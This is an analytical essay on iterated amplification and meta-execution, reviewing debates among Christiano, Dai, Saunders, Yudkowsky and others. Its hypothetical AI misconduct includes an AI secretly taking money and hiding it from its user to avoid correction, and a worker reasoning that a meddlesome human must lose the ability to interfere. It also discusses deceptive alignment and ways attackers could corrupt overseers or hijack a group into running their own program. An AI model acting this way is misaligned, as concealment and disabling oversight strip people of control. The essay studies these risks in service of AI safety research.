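A lookup table could replace a worker who receives only finitely many inputs. Saunders draws a practical test from this: anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could perform a task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth human overseers could.

The system gets only the judgement that a person can express in reply to a few words at a time. If a translator's skill appears only when she reads an entire sentence, the table won't contain it. The test is useful because it is easy to picture a thoughtful person at every point in the tree and mistakenly credit the system with that person's full judgement.

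The argument still holds if people answer the same input differently at different times, because the table can list several answers to each input, with one chosen at random. Memory is a more serious complication. If A′ remembers an earlier message, her next answer may depend on both that message and the new one. If each message comes from a set of 10⁸, there are 10¹⁶ possible pairs, far more than Christiano felt safe with. The reading limit therefore has to cover everything a worker has seen since starting. The combiners in the letter example stay within such a limit, since they read two answers of five words each, or ten words in total.

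The argument leaves open whether overseers who read only a little at a time can do difficult work. A NAND gate, a basic component of digital circuits, takes two binary inputs, so a table with four rows describes everything it does, yet enough of these gates can make up any digital computer. A table of 10⁸ human answers, consulted often enough, could in principle run a translation program. But someone would have to write the program and find a source for the knowledge in it.

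Christiano hoped that people would contribute more than a logic gate does. In one of his examples, a worker asked to list facts relating humans, age and the ocean answers that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. The input is tiny, but the answer draws on what the worker knows about the world.

This also affects the safety case. An inspector can judge whether a worker's answer to a question about children and the ocean is honest. But when a worker carries out only one step of a long calculation, that step may be correct and harmless even though the whole calculation does something nobody wants. As contributions get smaller, each worker becomes easier to test, but the tests show less about the group.

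### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

Dai used translation to show what is lost when each overseer reads only a small part of a text. Someone who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence by reading it, but may be unable to list the rules she follows. Without those rules, she cannot divide the work among people who each see two words.

Christiano accepted this and proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway", even though some abilities would be lost. Translation gets worse as the pieces get smaller, and eventually the system may be unable to translate any French, and its best suggestion may be to consult a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common queries.

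Christiano hoped that such an overseer could still use outside knowledge, including that of human experts. The system could consult translators and books or collect examples, then distil what it learned into an internal state, which could be as rich as anything a conventionally trained system would acquire. Using outside sources brings back some risk, but he thought this approach might at least separate that risk from the problem of training the agent. If someone corrupts an outside translator, the system receives a bad translation, which it can treat as untrusted, whereas corrupting an overseer puts bad behaviour into the training data as an example to follow.

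Dai was not convinced that the separation would gain much. If the basic agents do little more than carry out literal instructions, designers might as well apply machine learning to the outside sources directly. The original dilemma also returns when the system consults people outside it. For example, a long passage shown to a translator may contain an attack that corrupts her, but the system doesn't benefit from her skill if it shows her only short ones.

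Image recognition raises the same difficulty, since people recognise a cat at a glance but can't do so from six pixels. Saunders quotes Christiano's description of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and support this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims become simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that an amplified system could classify images by following the chain of claims in reverse.

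Only three rounds were played, and the game leaves out part of the problem. A debater who can see the whole image knows that it shows a cat and only has to find supporting claims, whereas a system of narrow readers has to work out from the pixels that it shows a cat. The game suggests that small claims can justify a correct answer, but finding the answer may be much harder.

### Understanding requests and staying corrigible

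Losing French might be tolerable, but Dai feared that the system would also lose the ability to understand what its user wanted. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it tries to help the user and keep them informed and in control. When Dai tried to describe how he would do this himself, he found that he would form a picture of the user from everything he knew, use it to interpret the request, and balance the literal request against the user's values and continued control. Much of this relied on knowledge and judgement that he could not put into words, like a translator's skill.

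Dai pointed out that people with a shallow understanding of a language often fail to notice when a sentence is ambiguous, so they don't know to ask what it means. Overseers who read only small pieces of the input might likewise take requests too literally. Dai saw no clear way for a system to learn corrigibility safely, because large pieces may contain an attack and small ones leave out much of what the system needs to learn.

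Christiano replied that he meant something narrower by corrigibility. Dai had imagined asking an AI to make some money and the AI secretly hacking into his bank, not realising that he would object. Christiano did not count this as incorrigible, but said it would be if the AI kept the theft secret because it knew that its user would otherwise correct it. He thought it much more plausible that training could rule out this deliberate evasion than the mistake in Dai's example.

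His plan had three parts. First, the system should reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour. Second, researchers should find out whether this creates a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which the system and its user keep correcting errors and moving towards good outcomes. Third, the system should be competent enough to start inside that range. He thought Dai's objections applied mostly to the third part.

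Dai then acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood the term, though he noted that Christiano's earlier description had included helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Christiano called Dai's essay a reasonable response to his own published writing and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his current ideas.

The narrower meaning makes corrigibility look more achievable for workers who read little, because it takes less understanding of people to avoid deceiving them than to anticipate everything they would object to. But a literal-minded system could still cause its user serious problems, for example by robbing a bank in good faith. Christiano thought that a competent system would avoid this mistake and that the mistake was not severe enough to put the system outside the basin. Nobody had evidence about how competent such a limited overseer would be.

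Even the narrower kind of corrigibility requires some care in dividing tasks. In Saunders's example, a worker must find out what action the user wants, and asks one helper what the user's values are and another what action is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless on its own, but together the answers lead to an action based on a guess about the user's values. If the guess is wrong, the action may be harmful, and the second helper has no reason to check with the user first.

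Christiano suggested changing the second question to ask what one should do given these best guesses about the user's values. One answer could be to ask the user for more information. Dai and Saunders had both read his work closely but still misunderstood his original point about this example. A worker who sees only a few words and some pointers would have to recognise the same distinction every time it arose. Christiano agreed that the human operator had to do more than be sensible. He expected this to go well mainly because he thought researchers would develop a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

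Saunders suggested in the 2018 discussion that preparing overseers in advance could make up for narrow reading. The limit applies only to what overseers read during a task, not to what they learn beforehand. Designers could train them in AI safety, write a manual with a checklist of ways small questions can mislead, and test them with difficult queries before they start. This preparation would take place in ordinary circumstances, so it should not expose overseers to the attacks that the limit is meant to prevent.

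In the letter example, a worker could take a course on fraud before reading her ten words. She would then recognise "release fee due before your inheritance clears" as a sign of fraud. A low-bandwidth overseer can therefore know a great deal, and the lookup table would record the answers of a well-prepared person. Dai doubted that preparation could supply everything, because he found it hard to think of training that would enable people who see only tiny inputs to model a user and reliably detect errors in the model, unless it taught them to carry out an algorithm that someone had already written.

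### When the worker becomes a transistor

Dai asked how a system of narrow readers could translate as well as the best machine translators of the time, which learned from pairs of sentences. The only way he knew was for people to carry out the neural network's calculations at a very low level. Each person would act as a "human transistor" or "human neuron" and ignore everything they knew about the meanings of words, which would leave no reason to involve people.

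Christiano gave two reasons why amplification could still help. The first is that an algorithm might work but take exponentially long to run, and amplification with distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete with other AI systems. The second is that even workers with small inputs can express much more than hand-written code. He considered the first reason more important. When Dai pointed out that this use of amplification required no human overseer, only an algorithm in the human's place, Christiano agreed that this was a real possibility.

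Christiano was looking for what he called a universal core of reasoning, a set of simple questions and answers that could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if a system used them often enough. If people are capable of such behaviour, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person can articulate in a lifetime would be one. Finding a small core is much harder. Christiano did not expect it to contain answers to deep philosophical questions, and thought it would more likely describe how people go about answering them. He also did not expect it to understand users well at first, but he wanted it to become more competent through amplification without starting to optimise in incorrigible ways.

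Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand. Otherwise it would use a messy core learned from humans. People could evaluate an explicit core directly, and the trained model would not need to resemble a person. If the core were messy, the system would still depend on human answers that nobody could fully explain, so it would matter a great deal whether a model reproduced them faithfully.

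One commenter on Saunders's essay objected to treating explicit reasoning as less human. The commenter argued that people already break mathematics problems into steps, and nobody thinks this makes them less human. The commenter added that when people judge explicit reasoning to be better than their intuitions, it usually is better by their own values. Dai agreed with that, but pointed out that narrow reading forces people to reason explicitly even when they think intuition would work better. The commenter later moved closer to Dai's view and expected the individual tasks to be "absolutely tiny" and to require enormous amounts of structure.

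The disagreement seems to be about whether a very large group reasoning explicitly can match one person's intuition. If it can, losing that intuition only means the system needs more time and computing, much of which distillation may save. Otherwise, limiting how much each worker reads makes the system worse at some tasks, no matter how many workers there are.

### When the pieces are harder to learn than the task

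A tree of workers can be able to do a task in principle and still be useless for training. In Christiano's plan, the system translates a text by working out its meaning and expressing that in the other language. Workers would ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which grammatical rules could have produced it, and what would be surprising if it were true. Dai observed that this makes the model learn linguistics as a step toward learning translation. In 2018, machine-learning systems could translate but could not apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability.

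His example is somewhat less convincing now because current language models can both translate and discuss grammar and idioms. The general problem remains for any task that a model can learn to do directly before it can learn the steps people would use to explain it.

Dai also gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule, which a model might learn to do directly from measurements. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would instead divide the task into parts of a simulation, which could be much harder to learn. One who doesn't would have to organise helpers to invent quantum mechanics.

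Christiano agreed that the full set of subtasks must not be much harder to learn than the original task. He did not mind if the tree of subtasks was enormous, since nobody would run it in full. In the molecule case, he thought the system should look for whatever structure lets an ordinary learned model make the prediction. That structure might sometimes be an opaque rule that happens to work, and people would then need a separate argument that the rule was safe.

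This reply makes narrow reading more competitive but weakens its connection to human work. An inspector can see that a worker applied a rule correctly without learning why the rule predicts anything. Christiano himself thought searching for trees that perform well would be "scary business", because it brings back all the usual problems with machine learning.

A related difficulty is how the system would learn from its mistakes. When a neural translator gets a sentence wrong, training can adjust its weights, but Dai could not see how anyone would find the responsible workers in an enormous tree, especially if the overseer's own knowledge was at fault. Saunders suggested tracing an incorrect word back to the worker who produced it and then examining that worker's inputs. He also proposed a database of background knowledge that the system could amend. In his example, a system breaks a vase because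 it does not know that vases are breakable. It then adds that fact to the database, where the next worker who looks up the vase will find it.

Dai asked what would happen if the overseer lacked a whole concept, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating). A worker could not look the concept up in a list of corrected translations. Christiano replied that ordinary learned systems improve without doing scientific research and that iterated amplification should use the same mechanism, though he did not know exactly what that would look like. It therefore remains open whether a system of readers who each see only a small piece of text could keep up with models trained directly on whole sentences.

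### Who favoured which overseer

Saunders initially pictured the high-bandwidth version, then concluded that Christiano intended the low-bandwidth one. As Saunders understood him, Christiano considered low bandwidth the most likely way to protect the overseer from attacks. Christiano also thought it might be possible to keep high bandwidth and make the final model secure by other means, even if the human overseer was not.

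Saunders still saw good reasons to study high-bandwidth overseers. If people who can read freely fail at a task, people who can read only a few words will fail too. If those who read freely succeed, researchers may be able to divide their work further, into pieces small enough for low-bandwidth overseers. He also thought high-bandwidth overseers could serve as a temporary measure, for limited tasks and a limited time, if nothing better was ready.

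Christiano may have been less committed to the narrow version than Saunders believed. In a later discussion with Evan Hubinger, Dai recalled that Christiano was still "50/50" between the two versions when he last talked about them. Christiano did not confirm this in that discussion.

Hubinger thought that a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, though he would have liked it to work. He preferred some form of filtering for strange and hostile inputs. He also expected the human to drop out of the process fairly quickly, being useful mostly at the beginning, before the model learned to divide tasks properly. After that, the model would consult copies of itself.

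Competitiveness matters because developers may choose a less safe system if the safer one performs much worse. Designers who want to keep the ten-word limit in use must continue to run 255 calls per letter and accept whatever the workers miss by never seeing the whole letter.

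## Making a group harder to corrupt than its members

Limiting what each worker reads reduces the number of possible attacks, but some short inputs may still be attacks, and a model that imitates the worker well will fail on the same ones. To remove these weaknesses gradually, Christiano proposed in October 2016 training a first model to imitate a person, then combining many copies of that model into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. The next model trains on the group's behaviour, and the process repeats. He called the combining step security amplification. At best it removes the weaknesses that came from the person, but training can add others.

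A model produced this way would differ from its overseer by design, because each new model should have fewer weaknesses than the last, even if it is no more capable.

### Random failures and attacks

Christiano separates attacks from random failures. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification would combine several people like him into a group that fails only one day in a billion.

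Delegation makes random failures more common, so the method needs a way to counter them. If a decision depends on ten helpers who each fail 1 per cent of the time, and any one failure spoils the result, the decision fails 9.6 per cent of the time. In the letter example, 255 workers who each fail once in a thousand calls would spoil more than a fifth of the verdicts.

Christiano's remedy is to have three copies of an agent discuss a decision and vote on it. Each copy proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of, and the software picks at random from the proposals with the most votes. Two malicious copies can win the vote, but this rarely happens if each copy rarely fails. With one malicious copy, the vote helps only if the two honest copies can recognise a good proposal better than chance, because picking proposals at random would make the group fail as often overall as a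 single copy. The table shows the best case, in which copies fail independently and two honest copies always win.

| Chance that one member fails | Chance that at least two of three fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

An attack makes failure likely on a particular input, as in the bottom rows. If a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies persuades all ten. A vote among them doesn't help, and at a 90 per cent failure rate it makes the outcome slightly worse.

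Even against random failures, voting is harder for people than for computers. Engineers can run a calculation three times and take the majority result because there is one right answer. But two honest combiners might express the same point as "pay by Friday or else" and "demands transfer before Friday", which a program would count as a disagreement. Christiano describes an extreme case in which each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If honest agents can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent.

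Long tasks are harder still, because an agent's first action may make sense only as part of a plan that the others don't know. If that agent fails later, the others can't continue unless all three have already agreed on the plan. The members also need roughly equal abilities, since one malicious superintelligence would probably influence a discussion far more than two friendly humans would.

The discussion takes time away from the task, so voting makes the group less capable. Suppose a vote makes failures R times rarer and costs an amount of capability Δ, while a round of delegation makes failures R′ times more common and adds capability Δ′. Alternating between them can improve both reliability and capability if

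Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if R is 100 and R′ is 10, one vote cancels the damage from two rounds of delegation, so those two rounds must add more capability than the vote takes away. Christiano considered this condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

Voting also misses errors that every member shares. When Christiano offered prizes for criticism of his method in 2018, one respondent argued that a model trained on corrigible behaviour learns only an approximation of it. Copies of that model then use the approximation to judge one another. The vote removes members who stray from the group's current standard, but that standard can drift a little further from the original in each round.

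### Splitting an attack into safe pieces

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly. Each round of security amplification should multiply that difficulty. If every round doubles it, ten rounds make an attack 1,024 times harder to find, compared with 11 times harder if each round only added the original amount of work.

In a later essay, he explained how this might work by giving each question a level of complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k_0 be the complexity of the simplest questions, which nobody can usefully split any further. His argument goes roughly as follows:

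1. A group can answer any question more complex than k_0 by splitting it into strictly simpler questions.
2. By definition, no question simpler than k_A is an attack on a member.
3. k_A is greater than k_0, so the group can still split the simplest attack.
4. The group therefore turns that attack into pieces that are safe for its members.
5. If a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible, the simplest attack on the group is more complex than k_A.

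Designers can then build a group out of groups and raise the threshold again. Christiano hoped that after enough rounds, no attacker could reach the complexity needed to corrupt the group.

If k_A is no greater than k_0, some attack is as simple as a question that nobody can split. The group would have to show that whole question to one member, so adding members wouldn't help. Meta-execution is meant to let the group split a question without showing all of it to any one member.

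Christiano has also described the aim as reducing unfamiliar inputs to familiar subtasks. This would help a model that copies one worker handle distribution shift, because the model would receive only subtasks like those in its training data. A model that copies the whole group gets the group's protection only if it learned to respond to attacks as the group would, and those attacks may never have appeared in training.

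### What makes a question complex

Complexity in this argument has little to do with how hard a question is to answer. Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. He might type a random string, think of an event in his life and ask about it, or divide up the space of possible questions and flip a coin at each branch. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, the complexity of Q is

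k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

If complexity is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, each extra bit makes a question half as likely. Christiano's guesses of 10⁸ and 10³⁰ draws correspond to about 26.6 and 99.7 bits, so he was in effect guessing that k_A lies between them.

Attacks could be individually rare but numerous. Suppose there are a million of them, each with a probability of one in 10¹². Each has a complexity of about 40 bits, but about one random draw in a million will be an attack. Christiano therefore also defined complexity for a distribution of questions, η, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions Q. This is roughly the logarithm of how many draws from µ it takes to get one draw from η. An attacker who is equally likely to choose any of the million attacks has a complexity of only about 20 bits by this measure.

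Splitting can reduce complexity because the same subquestion often comes up in many different contexts. Someone might ask "when did [a] happen?" while working out whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression or a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano builds this into µ. Half the time, the process first draws a question and then picks one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If each question has N subquestions, then

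µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum runs over all the questions Qᵢ that lead to the subquestion Q′. The 2 is there because the process uses this strategy half the time, and the N because it then picks one of N subquestions.

The bound guarantees that Q′ is simpler than its parent question if that parent has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to Q′. For N = 16, this is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits about its parent. If 64 equally likely questions lead to Q′, then Q′ is more than twice as likely as any one of them, and so more than one bit simpler. If only 16 equally likely questions lead to Q′, the bound is half the probability of a single parent, which doesn't show that Q′ is simpler.

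Many letters could contain "account before Friday or I shall have to tell your", so a worker who reads those words learns little about which letter they came from. A strange phrase that appears in only one letter reveals almost as much as the whole letter would. An attacker can write strange phrases, and the bound gives the least protection in these cases.

Christiano wrote that "there's no way" this was the right definition and expected that people could find a better one. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions that forms a small-set expander, a network in which most connections from any small set of points lead outside the set. Presumably this would stop an attacker from finding a small cluster of odd questions that lead mainly to one another. µ is also impractical to calculate, because it depends on everything that one well-meaning person might think of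 asking.

### What 100 million tests would show

Even if splitting works, somebody has to check that people answer the simple questions safely. Christiano estimated that a person who produces a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year. Producing 10⁸ questions at that rate would take 500 person-years, or 50 years for ten people.

Christiano thought testers could go faster by looking for attacks instead of drawing questions at random. He suspected that a little effort of this kind would let them find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often. Ten people could then do the equivalent of 20 million to 2 billion random draws in a year. Reaching the target of 10⁸ in one year would require at least a 50-fold improvement, and he had no measurements to support his guess. He also pointed out that one attempt can generate many questions and that people need to test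 only the likely attacks. He would have been surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer who was aware of the known problems. If it did, he suspected that designers could strengthen the overseer against it.

Suppose someone did make 10⁸ independent random draws and found no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. We could therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10⁸. That would be impressive for one worker, but a large system could still fail many times. For example, the letter tree would make 10¹⁰ calls in judging about 39 million letters, and at that rate about 300 of those calls could fail. If the failures came from particular inputs, a vote among identical workers wouldn't remove them.

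Christiano's faster method, searching for attacks, can't establish the 3-in-10⁸ bound, because that calculation requires randomly drawn questions. The value of the search depends instead on how good the testers are at finding weaknesses.

Neither kind of testing rules out a deliberate attack, because a fraudster who finds one rare input that works can put it in every letter. Random tests would help against the fraudster only if splitting had already turned the letter into ordinary questions, so the testing argument depends on the splitting argument.

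### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

In his 2016 proposal, Christiano considered three kinds of weakness and looked for one that would remain just as easy to exploit after a round of amplification.

He first imagined a worker who fails when shown the phrase "not playing solitaire". Designers can't rely on finding the phrase and banning it, because they also need protection from attackers smarter than they are. With meta-execution, nobody has to read the whole phrase, because a separate copy of the worker sees each word and other workers combine the meanings through pointers, as they did with the sentence about undisciplined children.

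Workers still have to write to one another, so an attacker might trick one of them into writing the phrase. Christiano suggests that workers randomly vary what they write. The attacker then has to create a situation in which a worker is likely to use those exact words anyway, which is probably much harder than putting them in a letter. He also considers a worker who fails just from thinking of the phrase, for example after seeing "not playing so…" and completing it in her head. If the phrase is as common as "one more", he thinks there is probably no way to help, because the worker wasn't secure enough to start with.

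The ten-word limit in the letter example would give little protection against such a phrase. A three-word phrase placed at random would fall entirely within one worker's ten words 80 per cent of the time, and the attacker could choose its position to make sure it did. Protection would require splitting the text into single words, which takes far more work. Christiano hoped to spread this work over several rounds, with one round splitting a long message into sentences and another splitting the sentences into words.

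Christiano's second case is an argument that convinces people whether or not it is true. People may judge one another's arguments fairly well but have no defence against arguments from a much more intelligent source. Hiding individual words doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide whether the argument is sound. Christiano would split up that decision too, so that one worker might check whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without seeing their contents. He believed that people could find procedures that are more accurate than intuition and at least slightly more abstract, but he treated this largely as a question for experiments.

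He also needed to define when an argument is unreasonably convincing. His test is whether a person who fully understood how she came to accept the argument would still think she should have. Even if she looks back over the steps and finds them convincing, one step may have fooled her, in which case the group can split that step further. Or the whole sequence may have fooled her, even though she examined it.

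An attacker might exploit this by finding a fixed point, which is an argument that convinces the worker, convinces her again when she reviews how she was convinced, and keeps convincing her in every further review. More rounds of amplification would then not help, because finding an attack would never become harder than finding this one argument. Christiano found it very hard to imagine a plausible example that was plainly wrong. He also wondered whether an argument that survives every review is simply convincing for reasons the person endorses.

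His difficulty in finding an example isn't very reassuring, because the argument is supposed to come from something more intelligent than him. A shared blind spot may be enough to mislead the group. Suppose one letter in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a test gives the right answer for 99 per cent of fraudulent letters and 99 per cent of honest ones. A worker who overlooks how rare fraud is will conclude that a flagged letter is 99 per cent likely to be fraudulent, although the true figure is about 1 per cent. If she reviews her reasoning, she may repeat the mistake. The group could correct her by asking a helper to count how many honest letters the test would flag, but someone would first have to see a reason to ask.

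In the third case, the attacker exploits an intuition that the worker can't explain or break down. She may be able to answer a question within twenty seconds but not say why she chose that answer. For instance, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might upset her so much that she gives an irrational answer. The attacker could then arrange a problem so that the result depends on that answer.

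Christiano suggests asking the same question in many slightly different ways, examining it abstractly for signs of trouble, and comparing her reactions to similar questions. The group should also give her answer limited weight, as one piece of evidence. If an intuition survives all this, he isn't sure what grounds anyone would have for calling it a vulnerability, though he doesn't claim that designers could then relax. Varying the question helps if her mistake depends on the wording, but if the intuition itself is wrong, every version produces the same mistake, just as the same argument corrupts ten copies of one person.

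### Harmless steps in a harmful computation

One entry in the 2018 prize contest argued that the group could remain vulnerable even if splitting protected every worker. Meta-execution can run any computer program. Workers could keep the program's memory behind one pointer and its current position behind another, then carry out one step at a time. A letter might contain instructions that lead the group to run a program of the attacker's choice, even though no worker reads anything dangerous. Limiting the number of operations would eventually stop the program, but would not control what it does before then.

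A particular group might not be so flexible, but the entrant thought that any group useful for answering general questions probably would be. Computer systems often acquire this flexibility by accident. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker who can't add code to a computer chains together fragments of code already there. The entrant feared that an attacker could use workers' ordinary habits in a similar way.

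Saunders added that designers might have to accept this flexibility and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or rarely succeed. In that case, limiting what each worker sees could make matters worse, because the group would have a harder time noticing an attack. Christiano gave the entry $3,000 and described it as a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks.

The group's ability to run any program becomes a weakness when the letter determines which program it runs. A clerk with a pencil and enough paper can also run any program, but doesn't obey every instruction that comes in the post, and can see that a letter contains orders by reading the whole thing. A worker who sees only a few words and two pointers may be unable to tell whether the next step came from the user or the letter. The letter tree is less exposed because its shape is fixed and it stops after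 255 calls. But it can only judge letters, and a general system needs workers who can create new helpers as they go.

A group can also go wrong without an attacker. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018), Christiano wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that the same is true of a single well-meaning person who carries out a long enough computation.

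He saw two main ways this could happen. First, a large group may select for messages and habits that spread well, and some of these could come to act like agents pursuing goals of their own. He thought applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, but he lacked the tools to analyse it properly.

Second, workers may build a harmful plan out of questions that each look harmless, like the pair of questions about the user's values. Christiano also suggested that a worker should never ask only for the fastest way to make the user some toast, but should ask for the advantages and disadvantages at the same time, so that the search for speed doesn't ignore everything else the user cares about. Similarly, a worker who reasons backwards from a goal might conclude that a meddlesome human must lose the ability to interfere. The worker has to notice that this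 step is bad even if it would help achieve the goal.

Both problems affect the fifth step of the splitting argument, which assumes that corrigible members make a corrigible group. Christiano hoped to establish safety by induction. If the members have a certain property, the group should have it too, and so should the model trained on the group, and so on through every round. He acknowledged under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that nothing automatically preserves alignment. One solution would be to find a stronger property that survives each round, which Dai described as alignment plus some unknown X. Another would be to change how amplification organises its members. Without one of these, the system might be unsafe even if every worker were protected from attack.

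### What became of the idea

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't give a reason in the note. One possible reason, suggested by his essay on splitting questions, is that splitting up a question doesn't teach workers which kinds of optimisation to avoid. The objection about arbitrary programs would be another good reason. It is a guess that he had either in mind.

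In the original proposal, Christiano thought the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all while preserving alignment. Even if it did, he expected it would be hard to tell whether it had made the system more secure. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, which made him considerably more optimistic. But he gave no measured results, and he wasn't sure that meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

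He proposed two experiments that need only people. In the first, researchers would compare the judgements of a group that sees arguments only in pieces with those of people who read the same arguments whole. In the second, which would test the magic-phrase case fairly directly, researchers would choose a simple idea and check whether a worker can make good decisions without ever encountering it, even when someone is trying to slip it in. In the 2018 discussion, he also hoped experiments would show how people split complex tasks and where the splitting introduces incorrigible optimisation.

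Little work seems to have followed under the names "security amplification" or "meta-execution". A reader of the 2016 proposal later searched LessWrong, a forum where researchers had discussed it, and found one passing mention of either term in three years. The reader asked whether people no longer thought the problem was important or had run out of ideas. Someone replied that both approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

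In later theoretical work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, takes a much stricter view of random testing. ARC studies ways to work out how a neural network behaves from its internal structure. Its researchers may never assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples. ARC hopes this discipline will help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different aim.

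These rules would also forbid inferring a low average failure rate from 10⁸ safe answers, even though that inference is statistically sound when the answers are independent random draws. They don't provide a value for k_A or show that groups are harder to attack than their members. Sampling is probably the only practical way to assess a human worker, since nobody can identify a person's weaknesses from the structure of her brain, but researchers can at least inspect a trained imitator directly.

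## Whether models that copy people keep the limits of human skill and memory

Christiano's plans for protecting a group of workers begin with a model that imitates one person, but an exact imitation may be hard to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2018 that copying someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that a scholar can't tell apart from Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Eli, a reader of the exchange, explained that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

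If Yudkowsky is right, a model that exactly imitates a limited overseer does not share the overseer's limits. It has whatever abilities it needs to predict what the overseer would do, and it gives the overseer's answer because training rewards that answer.

Yudkowsky still thought exact imitation was the most interesting part of the method. Suppose someone trains an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as send hidden signals by switching the computer's memory on and off. An exact copy of a trustworthy person avoids this problem, because its output has only the properties the person's would have.

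Yudkowsky saw problems with both exact and inexact copies. He argued that a model that could exactly copy a person's thinking over a whole day would already be dangerously powerful, and developers would need it before the method had made anything safe. Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on how it differs from the person. He would accept a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent, but not one that merely seemed human to other people, since it could have any harmful property that people fail to notice.

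The first problem is smaller for the workers in the letter example, because predicting the five words someone writes after reading ten surely takes less ability than predicting a day of her thinking. The second problem remains, because even a short answer can differ from hers in ways that nobody checks.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expected inexact copies to make many mistakes, but he wanted to train them so that they could be much less intelligent than the person without becoming misaligned. He hoped that a smarter overseer who could see some of the model's reasoning could recognise actions chosen for a bad purpose. He also wanted methods for finding the situations where a model was most likely to behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely give up hope for the plan.

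This reply applies to copies that are less capable than the person, but less clearly to copies that are more capable, because the overseer has to be smarter than the model.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a good imitator wouldn't do something no human has ever done. They are concerned with human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

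Cohen and Hutter also respond to the objection that a learner that prefers simple rules might learn "do this as well as possible" instead of "do this as a human would", because the first is often simpler. They reply that training scores a rule on how well it fits all the data, and the data show people acting far from optimally. A rule that predicts human behaviour in most situations and perfect behaviour in a few would be needlessly complicated. They describe ordinary human planning as "a bit lazy" and don't see how simulating a perfect planner would help predict it.

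This is a good argument that a copy won't differ extremely from humans, because any comparison with people would expose the difference. It is much weaker against moderate differences, such as having the overseer's habits but making half as many mistakes. It is also weaker for a copy of the whole tree. If 255 people working together can reach a verdict that none of them could reach alone, the fact that no single human has done something is poor evidence that the copy won't do it.

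### Averaging out mistakes

A model that copies people can outperform all of them by leaving out their mistakes, without having learned anything they don't know. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Software then raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, rescales the results to add up to one, and uses them to pick an answer. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the software almost always picks the most likely answer.

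Suppose 40 per cent of workers in each of two groups recognise "release fee due before your inheritance clears" as a sign of fraud. In the first group, the other 60 per cent are split equally among six different mistakes. In the second, they all mistake the fee for an ordinary bill. The table shows how often a perfectly trained copy of each group would give the right answer.

| Temperature | Right answers if mistakes differ | Right answers if everyone makes the same mistake |
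|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the sampling temperature works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it makes the model repeat a common misconception every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that some such adjustment is necessary in a simple setting. Suppose k people all answer the same kinds of input and contribute equally to the training data. If person i has an average score of Rᵢ, a model that reproduces their combined probabilities scores

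R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k.

At τ = 1, the model's expected performance is an average of the people's, so it can't beat the best person. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best person if the most common answer is better on average than that person's answers. This can happen even with a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random, so designers can't prevent it by using only one overseer.

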